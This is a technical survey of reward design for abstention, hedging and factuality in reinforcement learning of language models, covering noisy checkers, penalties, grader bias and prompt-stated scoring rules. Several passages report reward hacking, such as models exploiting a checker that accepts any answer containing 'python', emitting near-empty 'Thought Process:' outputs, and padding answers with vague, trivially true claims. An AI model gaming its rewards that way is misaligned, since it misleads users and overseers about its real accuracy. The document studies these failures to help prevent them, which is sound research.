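Most research on imperfect checks in reinforcement learning uses a pass-or-fail reward, with no separate score for abstention. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this case for GRPO, assuming that errors occur at random. The difference between the average advantages of good and bad answers is proportional to

J = 1 − a − b.

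If J is positive, the model improves, though more slowly than with a perfect check. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it learns to prefer bad answers. The team added artificial errors while training a small model to write Python code and saw the predicted change at J = 0. They concluded that as long as J stays positive, noise affects how fast the model learns but not the eventual outcome.

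That reassurance does not hold when the reward gives abstention a fixed score. With a penalty L, good answers average 1 − a(1 + L) points and bad ones average b(1 + L) − L. The difference is (1 + L)J, so good answers still score higher than bad ones when J is positive. But abstention always scores 0. With L = 9, a = 0.15 and b = 0, J is high, at 0.85, yet good answers average −0.5 points, so the model would learn to abstain even when it has a good answer.

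J can be negative in practice. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models on 50 valid and 50 invalid references and found an average accuracy of 38%. On a balanced test, accuracy below 50% means a and b add up to more than 1. The best model caught every invalid reference but rejected 88% of the valid ones.

Checks of mathematical answers are better but still imperfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in training rewards. Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong mathematical answer, but on average they reject 7 to 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting or notation. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65% of correct answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a language-model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

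Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of errors matters more than their frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit predictable ones. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the check wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". In another, a model trained against a judge that was easy to fool ended up writing little more than "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. A citation judge that passes any official-looking source, or one that credits vague claims, could create a similar incentive.

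False acceptances don't always grow this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak software tests that accept some wrong programs and found no amplification during training in any of three model families. Those tests still distinguished right from wrong on average, so J was positive. This is encouraging for ordinary gaps in a check, but it doesn't cover a flaw that a model can trigger at will.

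Replacing a rule-based check with a language model has mixed results for the same reason. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), some model-based checkers improved the trained model by an average of 2.3 points over rule-based ones, but others could be exploited. *TinyV* (2025) takes a more limited approach, using a small language model to recheck rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The method suits a reward with a penalty because it targets the false rejections that can make abstaining the best choice. It can also accept wrong answers, and according to the survey, *TinyV* does not report how often.

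Error rates measured before training can soon become out of date. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that works without reference answers, and its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models producing the answers became stronger. At 83%, any penalty below about 4.9 would reward a model for answering everything. The same checker rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. A penalty corrected using average error rates would therefore still discourage good answers to hard questions. The developer needs to measure a and b on the model's own answers throughout training, separately for easy and hard questions.

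## Scoring hedged, vague and partial answers

A model that faces a harsh penalty can hedge or give a vaguer answer instead of answering in full or abstaining. Asked about the Hector, it could reply "probably 15 September 1773", which makes the same claim as a full answer with less confidence, or "some time in 1773", which makes a weaker claim. A penalty that works for full answers can fail if the grader scores these replies carelessly.

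### Hedging as a third option

Suppose a full answer earns 1 point if correct and loses 3 if wrong, a hedged answer earns or loses half a point, and abstaining earns 0. If the hedge makes the same claim as the full answer, both have the same probability p of being correct. The expected scores are

full answer: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

hedged answer: 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5.

Hedging beats abstaining when p is above 0.50. The full answer beats the hedge when 4p − 3 > p − 0.5, which means p > 2.5/3, or about 0.83. Hedging is therefore best when p is between 0.50 and about 0.83, so allowing a hedge raises the threshold for a full answer from 0.75 to about 0.83.

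In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model now gives 40 full answers instead of 60. It hedges on 20 questions it used to answer in full, where it is 80% confident, and on 20 it used to decline, where it is 60% confident. Its expected score rises from 36 to 40.

As in confidence-based marking, each step up is a separate bet. If a hedge earns r when right and loses s when wrong, replacing it with a full answer gains another 1 − r or loses another L − s. The model should do so when

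p > (L − s)/(1 − r + L − s).

Any hedge that is worth giving below the original threshold raises the threshold for full answers. To keep that threshold at 0.75 while offering the half-point hedge, the developer should lower L from 3 to 2. Moving from the hedge to a full answer then gains 0.5 if the answer is right and loses 1.5 if it is wrong, which again requires odds of 3 to 1.

If a lenient grader gives a hedge full credit when it is right and no penalty when it is wrong, the hedge's expected score is p. The full answer's expected score is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is lower than p unless p is exactly 1. Abstaining scores 0, which is also lower unless p is exactly 0. Hedging therefore scores highest at every confidence level in between, and raising the penalty has no effect because a model that hedges never incurs it.

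| Confidence (p) | Full answer (+1/−3) | Hedge (+0.5/−0.5) | Lenient hedge (+1/0) | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

Vague answers are also a problem because a weaker claim is more likely to be true. "Some time in the eighteenth century" is almost certain to pass, so it earns nearly 0.5 points on average under the half-point rule, even if the model would have to guess the exact date. The model would then never abstain, and it would give the exact date only if it were at least 87.5% confident.

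### Useful and evasive hedges

A hedge is useful if its wording matches the model's uncertainty, so that answers with "probably" are right more often than those with "possibly". It is evasive if it could hardly fail a check, whatever the truth. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, described earlier, puts a hedged right answer above abstaining and a hedged wrong answer below it. The half-point rule fits that ranking, but the lenient rule doesn't, because it scores a wrong hedge no lower than an abstention.

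A grader can catch a model that adds "probably" to everything by converting the wording into a probability and applying the Brier score. In the 100-question example, 70% of all the answers would be correct, so a model that expressed 70% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated. It would still lose an average of 0.21 points per question, compared with 0.13 for a model whose wording matched its actual confidence.

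This doesn't catch a vague claim, which can be both confident and true. To catch one, the grader can show a reader only the model's reply and ask them the original question. If the question asks for an exact date and the reply is "the eighteenth century", the reader still has about 36,500 dates to choose from. A test that takes less work is to replace the reference date with a wrong one and run the check again. If the reply still passes, it didn't answer the question and should score no higher than an abstention.

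### Long answers and the share of claims that pass

An essay or biography may contain dozens of claims, some more certain than others. Automatic graders usually split it into separate claims and search for evidence on each. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, give the standard measures. If S of an answer's T claims have support, then

precision = S/T, and recall = min(S/K, 1),

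where K is the number of correct claims expected for that kind of question. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

Scoring on precision alone favours short answers. An answer with one correct fact scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty correct facts. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim already in the answer, so the safest answer is the single claim the model is surest of.

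F1 has the same loophole as SimpleQA's F-score. Until an answer reaches K correct claims, its F1 score is 2S/(T + K), where S is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score.

A developer could instead award 1 point for each supported claim and deduct L for each failed one, so that the usual threshold applies to every claim. At L = 1, the earlier biography with 20 claims would have an expected score of 18, so it would be worth writing. But this rule gives a full point for every true claim, even an obvious or irrelevant one.

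### What models learn from these rewards

Models do learn these shortcuts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to write long factual answers. They report that rewarding factuality alone can teach a model to write much shorter, less detailed answers. When they also rewarded detail, an early model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

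Their final reward has three parts:

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μB.

The first part is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. In the third, B is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep the answer relevant. A response in the wrong format scores −1. The team trained on about 4,000 synthetic questions with a version of GRPO and compared several weights. These are averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging the win rate:

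| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

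The reward for precision and detail produced the best factuality scores but the least helpful answers, as the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant. The relevance term corrected this but slightly lowered precision. The team chose the version with the relevance term and without the detail term as its main model.

Precision alone didn't shorten the answers in this comparison. One likely reason is the extra 1 in the denominator. With it, one correct claim scores only 0.5, while twenty correct claims score 0.95. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) points out that the first term therefore rewards additional claims even when λ is zero.

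*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of vagueness. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B, another small open model, for the share of its claims that were supported, it learned to write high-level, trivially true statements, or correct but irrelevant ones. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Rewarding the share of claims that no source contradicted also made answers less relevant.

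Their alternative gives the whole response 1 point if a checking model finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents and 0 if it finds any. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed errors. The AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9.

Under this reward, an extra claim can never raise the chance of a response passing, and an expression of uncertainty earns the same full point as a correct answer. By the formula for the threshold, a model should then answer only when it is completely certain. The success therefore depended on the KL term, which kept the model answering by pulling it towards the original model. In one comparison, a KL coefficient of 0.001 produced brief, uninformative responses, while 0.003 prevented this. The team also stopped training if any test of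 general ability fell by more than 10%. A developer who copied the reward without these safeguards could get a model that says very little.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya and colleagues reran five training methods, including the three-part reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and could not fully reproduce the results of any. Their rerun of that reward used a tenth of the original training and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so it doesn't refute the published gains. It did show that the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the precision term outweighed the relevance term. Such claims appeared in 36% of the trained model's biographies, but other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher shares, so the reward may not have caused them.

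Precision can be misleading, as the results for FAITH, another of the five methods, show. Its reward was designed for short questions, and in this rerun the model wrote about one sentence per biography, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. It had the highest precision of any model tested, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but its recall was only 1.9%, compared with the untrained model's 47.2%. On more general instructions, most of its replies contained nothing to check. Its precision there was 10.1% if the evaluators counted those replies as zero and 78.1% if they left them out. A developer therefore has to decide in advance how to score a reply with no checkable claims, and giving it the same score as abstaining is a natural choice.

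Checking relevance helps but introduces its own errors. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions. However, human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked, so the true drop is probably smaller. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, so the reward can count what an answer leaves out as well as what it gets wrong. The reward also includes a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length, which should discourage padding.

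### Abstaining on single claims

Claim-level abstention means leaving out or marking the doubtful parts of an answer while keeping the rest. Luo and colleagues trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable before writing the final answer. To make the training examples, they checked the claims in each step against search results and labelled the step by the share of its claims that the results supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer, removing or softening anything that came from an unreliable step. In a sample of 1,000 rewrites, the factuality score rose from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewrites added no new information.

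With this training, Qwen3-8B's average F1 score across five benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 69.1. A version trained to abstain on whole questions scored 30.2. That comparison exaggerates the damage from whole-answer abstention, because F1 gives a refusal zero, the same as an answer in which every claim is wrong. The gap would be smaller under a rule that penalizes errors. Still, keeping the reliable half of a biography is usually more useful than withholding all of it.

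Replacing a doubtful step with "I don't know" doesn't work in a mathematical solution, because later steps depend on earlier ones. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore have the model output the whole solution and highlight the uncertain steps. They measured how much this raised the ratio of correct to incorrect content among the unflagged claims, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over many confidence thresholds. Their small model gained 0.183 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.019, or about 20% and 2% if the logarithms are natural. Their model's gain rose to 0.806 when it could decline whole problems, so it was better at recognising a problem it couldn't solve than at locating the faulty step.

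### How raters and model judges score hedges

The half-point rule depends on the grader recognising a hedged correct answer as correct, which many graders don't do. If a grader takes points off a correct answer for its hedge but gives a hedged wrong answer the full penalty, hedging scores worse than answering without a hedge at every confidence level above zero. Training against such a grader would remove even accurate hedges.

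*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured this bias in five models, all now old. The test took 2,000 answers that people had already marked as correct or incorrect and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges had a reference answer to compare with, and the added phrases didn't change the facts. These are the shares of correct GPT-4 answers that each judge accepted:

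| Judge | No added phrase | With an expression of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

For GPT-4o, hedging raised the false rejection rate from 7.3% to 26.3%. With the usual penalty of 3, a model certain of its answer would earn about 0.71 points on average by stating it plainly and lose 0.05 by hedging. Results for GPT-4-turbo show that the bias isn't inevitable, and the larger Llama model was much less affected than the smaller one. Rewording the judges' instructions reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

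The bias can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, answers from a stronger GPT model beat those from a weaker one 58.6% of the time. With expressions of uncertainty added, the stronger model's answers won only 22.8% of the time.

Expressions of uncertainty had almost no effect on human judges in the same study. Nine people marked 100 answers in three versions, and their accuracy was 87.3% without added phrases and 87.0% with expressions of uncertainty. But they had a reference answer and a clear instruction to judge correctness, and the people whose preferences train chatbots often have neither. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that these annotators were biased against uncertainty in text, and traced models' overconfident wording to this stage of training.

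Reward models trained on such preferences have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added hedges to right and wrong answers. All the reward models tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a hedged one, the opposite of what a penalty for confident errors should teach. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained the hedge. The researchers reduced the bias by locating the signal for uncertainty inside each reward model and correcting for it.

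In some settings, graders may give an answer a higher score just for sounding confident. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models grade job interviews, and hedged answers scored 2.610 on average, while confident ones scored 3.276. Three methods of reducing the bias narrowed the gap overall, but some models stayed biased or became more biased. Before using any model as a grader, a developer should therefore have it score the same answers with and without hedges and compare the results.

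### Training accurate wording

Removing a grader's bias only stops it from penalising hedges. To teach a model when to hedge, the reward has to depend on whether the wording was accurate. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, did this by scoring a reader's predictions instead of the text. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from Llama 2 7B, an early open model. A stronger model then summarised the paragraphs, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. For example, if 90% of the samples named the same band in answer to a music question, the summary would express high confidence in that band. Training on these summaries taught the model to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance".

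Reinforcement learning then made those phrases more accurate. The model wrote a paragraph about a trivia question, and a second model, acting as the reader, used only that paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer, which is a strictly proper score. A KL term limited how much the model changed during training.

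This reward penalizes both overconfidence and vagueness. Suppose a model is 70% sure of the Hector's date, and a reader spreads any remaining probability evenly over the other days of the century. If the model states 70% confidence, its expected score is about −3.8. Claiming 99% confidence lowers the score to about −4.5, and saying only "the eighteenth century" lowers it to about −10.5.

Band and colleagues compared their model with one trained only to include the correct answer. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated predictions from the new model's paragraphs, with similar or better accuracy. The improvement carried over to science questions and to biographies of 500 people, which were not part of the training.

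The trained models still made vague claims. On biographies, even the version trained only on summaries had a higher share of correct claims than the comparison model, and Band and colleagues attribute this to the summary-trained version's less precise claims. In a published example about the racing engineer Rory Byrne, the fully trained model hedged on his employers and birthplace but used the word "certain" for its claim that he had had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. This may be because the reward tested each paragraph on a single question, so safe generalities elsewhere in the text were not penalized.

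Later methods rely more on the model's own uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples and sorts the results into five levels, from completely uncertain to high confidence. GPT-5 writes example answers at each level, and the model trains on them so that it hedges without a special instruction. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to match its wording to its internal confidence. Human evaluators found the resulting model's wording more varied and natural than the generic phrases produced by an earlier training method.

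A hedge that matches a model's internal confidence can still mislead the user. If a model is internally 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, "almost certainly" reflects its confidence but overstates its accuracy. Band and colleagues' reward corrects for this because it uses the true answer. A developer who trains on internal confidence alone needs to check separately that answers with "almost certainly" are right about as often as the phrase suggests.

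## Stating the penalty in the prompt

The easiest way to apply a penalty is to put the scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. This requires no training, and a developer can change the penalty from one question to the next. It works only if the model estimates its chance of being correct and compares that with the threshold implied by the penalty. The leading models do this to some extent, but in several experiments, how often models abstained barely changed with the size of the penalty.

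### Four models on SimpleQA

The *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues provides the best evidence that frontier models respond to a stated rule. The team gave the four models listed below all the SimpleQA questions, both without a scoring rule and with rules equivalent to L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. For L = 3, the team told the models that abstaining would earn 75% of full credit and that they should abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%. For L = 0, the team told them never to abstain.

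The team ran each test with and without the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree or, at L = 0, picks the better one. These are the average scores per question:

| Model | Consistency check | No rule, scored at L = 0 | No rule, scored at L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
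| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points when the prompt stated no rule, but raised every score when it stated one, including at L = 3 and L = 9. Without a rule, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 71 right and 28 wrong answers per hundred questions. By a rough estimate from the table, the check withheld about 10 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones, which would improve the score at any penalty above about 0.53. The threshold is lower for the other three models.

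Stating the rule also helped, raising scores without the check by 0.03 to 0.20 points at L = 1. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the check, all four still scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the team had told it to abstain when it was less than 75% confident.

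At L = 3, the check helped Gemini 3 Pro more than the rule did. The model would have scored about 0.34 with only the check, but it scored below zero with only the rule. The check takes more computation, though, because every question requires two answers and a comparison.

Only the number in the prompt changed between L = 1 and L = 9, so that change caused the increase in abstention. But the team didn't ask the models how confident they were, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that overestimates its chance of being correct from one that estimates it well but applies too low a threshold.

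### Eleven models and penalties up to 100

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found a much weaker response. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Every prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and a control prompt gave no scores.

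On GSM8K, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On MedQA, they didn't abstain once in about 70,000 responses, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. With a penalty of L = 100, even a model with a 6% error rate would lose about 5 points per question on average, while one that always abstained would lose nothing.

Some models did abstain more on GPQA when the prompt stated a penalty. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a stated penalty to 20.8% at L = 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These rates were still far too low, since a penalty of 100 requires 99% confidence to justify answering and none of the models had an accuracy above about 74%.

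Models did not always abstain when they recognised their uncertainty. On one GSM8K question with L = 5, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that the wording was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong figure anyway. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer, and they train models with a penalty instead. That conclusion is too strong, since models did respond to the stated penalty on GPQA and in the *Nature* experiment, but a prompt alone left most of the problem unsolved.

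### Why the two experiments differ

Question difficulty probably explains part of the difference. The models got 85% to 96% of the GSM8K problems right, so a calibrated model's confidence would rarely fall below the 50% threshold at L = 1. Answering nearly every GSM8K question is reasonable at low penalties and becomes a clear mistake only at high ones. SimpleQA is harder. Its creators selected questions that were difficult for GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's page on *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version of the test. The sweep by Mohamadi and colleagues also supports the difficulty explanation, because the same models abstained more on GPQA under the same penalties.

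The prompts also differed. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold, while Mohamadi and colleagues stated only the points, so a model had to calculate that L = 25 requires 96% confidence. They also asked for "an answer that maximizes the expected reward", which may have encouraged models to answer instead of abstaining. Describing the rule as a penalty instead of a credit probably mattered less, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results with both in a small comparison.

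The models in the *Nature* experiment were also newer than most of those in the sweep. Because the two experiments differ in question difficulty, wording and model generation, comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed. Another 2026 study suggests that newer models and harder questions are not enough.

### Stated confidence and actual choices

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, to answer or abstain and to state their confidence. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA and the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. The team compared each choice with the one implied by the threshold formula and the model's stated confidence. Neither stated confidence nor abstention changed much as the penalty rose to 100.

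These results are for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The team divided the scores by 1 + L to keep the largest penalties from dominating the average. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that matched it | Score from the model's own choices | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
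| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least about 91% confident, so by its own estimates GPT-5-nano should have abstained on most questions. Using each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to keep improved the scores of all ten, which shows that their confidence estimates were useful but they did not act on them. The scores stayed below zero because the models were overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices matched its stated confidence most often, yet it had one of the lower scores, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model makes good decisions.

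The prompt may have contributed to the problem, because it told the models to provide their "best answer". When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to abstain when not confident enough, it made almost no difference, but they kept "best answer" in the prompt. A model's stated confidence may also differ from the internal estimate that guides its choice.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. According to Moon's (2026) summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the models' internal confidence predicted abstention, and in one model it helped to cause it. Large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they didn't follow it closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although even a blind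 guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

### Separating the wording from the number

A model may abstain more because the prompt mentions abstaining, whatever the penalty. Moon tested this in 12 versions of four small open models, using 500 short factual questions. These are the average abstention rates for several prompts, all but the last with a 75% threshold:

| Wording | Abstention rate |
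|---|---|
| The rule used by Kalai and colleagues | 20% |
| The same rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |
| The same rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| A penalty of 3 points, with "I don't know" worth 0 | 24% |
| A credit of 0.75 points for "I don't know" | 35% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |

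One extra line in the prompt raised abstention by 71 percentage points, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered it by 0.8 points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. Abstention was already at 93% with the extra line and a 50% threshold, so it had little room to rise. But abstention also rose by no more than 3.4 points in other models that started at 38% to 63%.

Some choices were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should not answer it at 90%, unless the prompt itself changes its confidence in its answer. Under the original rule, models broke this pattern at least once across five thresholds on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version of a model did so on 40%.

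Moon then removed the need to estimate confidence by showing each model its own answer and stating the probability that it was correct. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average response was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But in the ordinary test, where these two models had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points. A model that applies a rule to a stated probability therefore may not apply it to its own uncertainty.

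Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the frontier models in the *Nature* experiment responded more clearly to the same rule. But a high abstention rate at a single penalty doesn't show that a model of any size is following the threshold.

### Writing a rubric

A rubric should state the scores, the threshold they imply and the exact words for abstaining. For a penalty of 3, it might read:

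> Answer only if you are more than 75% sure that your answer is correct and that your quotation supports it. If both are true, you earn 1 point. If either is false, you lose 3 points. If you decide not to answer, reply only "I don't know", which earns 0 points.

This gives the model the threshold directly and makes clear that a correct answer with bad support also fails. If the check often makes mistakes, the developer should correct the penalty first, then state the resulting confidence threshold. Phrases such as "give your best answer" are best kept for L = 0, where the model should always guess.

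Answers are easier to score if the prompt tells the model what to reply when it abstains. Under the original rule in Moon's experiment, more than a third of abstentions were not declared in the first sentence, so a simple search for "I don't know" there would have missed them. But specifying the reply can raise abstention sharply, so developers should compare prompts with and without it. Other instructions can also affect abstention. In Moon's test, a request for brevity halved it.

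### A minimal test

A developer can test whether a model responds to the penalty by using about 500 questions with known answers, hard enough that the model gets roughly half of them right when it has to guess. The model should answer the same questions at L = 1, 3 and 9, with only the penalty and its matching threshold changed. Two more runs help interpret the results, one where the prompt allows the model to abstain but gives no scores, and one where the prompt tells it to always answer.

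The developer should compare coverage at each penalty, then count the questions that the model declined at a lower penalty but answered at a higher one. Some of these reversals will be random, and repeating one run unchanged shows how many to expect. With 500 questions, an abstention rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small changes between penalties may be random too. Accuracy when answering should be at least 50%, 75% and 90% at the three penalties. Below those levels, the model scores less than zero and would do better by never answering.

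| Result | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage falls and accuracy stays above each threshold | The model responds to the penalty | Check whether it withholds too many good answers |
| Coverage falls but accuracy is below the threshold | The model is overconfident or applies too low a threshold | Add a consistency check or state a higher penalty |
| Coverage is low and hardly changes | The model responds to the wording, not the number | Reword the abstention line |
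| Coverage is near 100% at every penalty | The model ignores the penalty, or the questions are too easy | Repeat the test with harder questions |

If rewording doesn't help, the developer can ask the model for a confidence estimate and have software apply the threshold, or train the model with the penalty. The newest frontier models in these experiments date from late 2025, so a developer using a later model should run the test on it instead of assuming it behaves the same way.

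## Training with a fixed penalty

A developer can build the penalty into the training reward, so that the model doesn't have to apply a scoring rule from its prompt. Developers usually train reasoning models with a right-or-wrong reward, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A three-outcome reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. The developer chooses L before training and keeps it fixed throughout. The rest of the training method can stay the same, but the prompts should tell the model that it may abstain.

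### Why right-or-wrong reward removes abstention

As in the earlier GRPO example, a right-or-wrong reward makes "I don't know" less likely whenever another response to the same question is correct. It never makes abstention more common, because a group with no correct answers provides no training signal.

A three-outcome reward can make abstention either rarer or more common. Suppose a group contains C correct answers, W wrong ones and some abstentions. Its average reward is negative when C is less than L × W, and an abstention, which scores 0, is then above average. Rearranging gives the condition under which the update encourages abstention:

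C/(C + W) < L/(1 + L).

The left side is the group's accuracy when answering, and the right side is the usual confidence threshold. GRPO therefore applies the threshold without needing the model to report its confidence. The accuracy estimate is rough when groups are small. At L = 10, a single wrong answer in a group of eight is enough for the update to encourage abstention, even if six of the other seven responses are correct.

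*TIAR* (2026) objects that L = 1 fixes the threshold at 50% regardless of how hard the questions are. It therefore raises the reward for abstaining as more of the model's attempts fail, from 0 points when half succeed to 1 point when none do. This changes how strongly training pushes towards abstention but leaves the threshold at 50%, where answering and abstaining still have the same expected reward. The threshold should also stay fixed if every error does the same harm, because a hard question already lowers the model's chance of being correct.

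### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much abstention a right-or-wrong reward removes. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them questions that have no answer, such as a word problem with a number missing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of these questions before training and 8% afterwards. Across three such sets, none of the trained models declined more than 16%.

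Their remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by an OpenAI model and give 1 point for replying "I don't know" to those, without adding a penalty. Three of the four models then declined between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable test questions. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely improved on unanswerable math questions until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. With the 10% mix, accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points on four sets of solvable problems, and by 3 to 10 percentage points on a fifth set, which had only 40 problems.

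The share of unanswerable problems works somewhat like a penalty. If a problem has a probability u of being unanswerable, and the model would otherwise solve it with probability q, refusing is worth u and answering is worth (1 − u)q. With a 10% share, a model that can't tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones should refuse whenever q is below about 11%. With a 50% share, it should refuse unless it is certain. Real models can partly tell them apart, but their accuracy on solvable problems still fell. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45% when half the problems were unanswerable, compared with 55% when none were.

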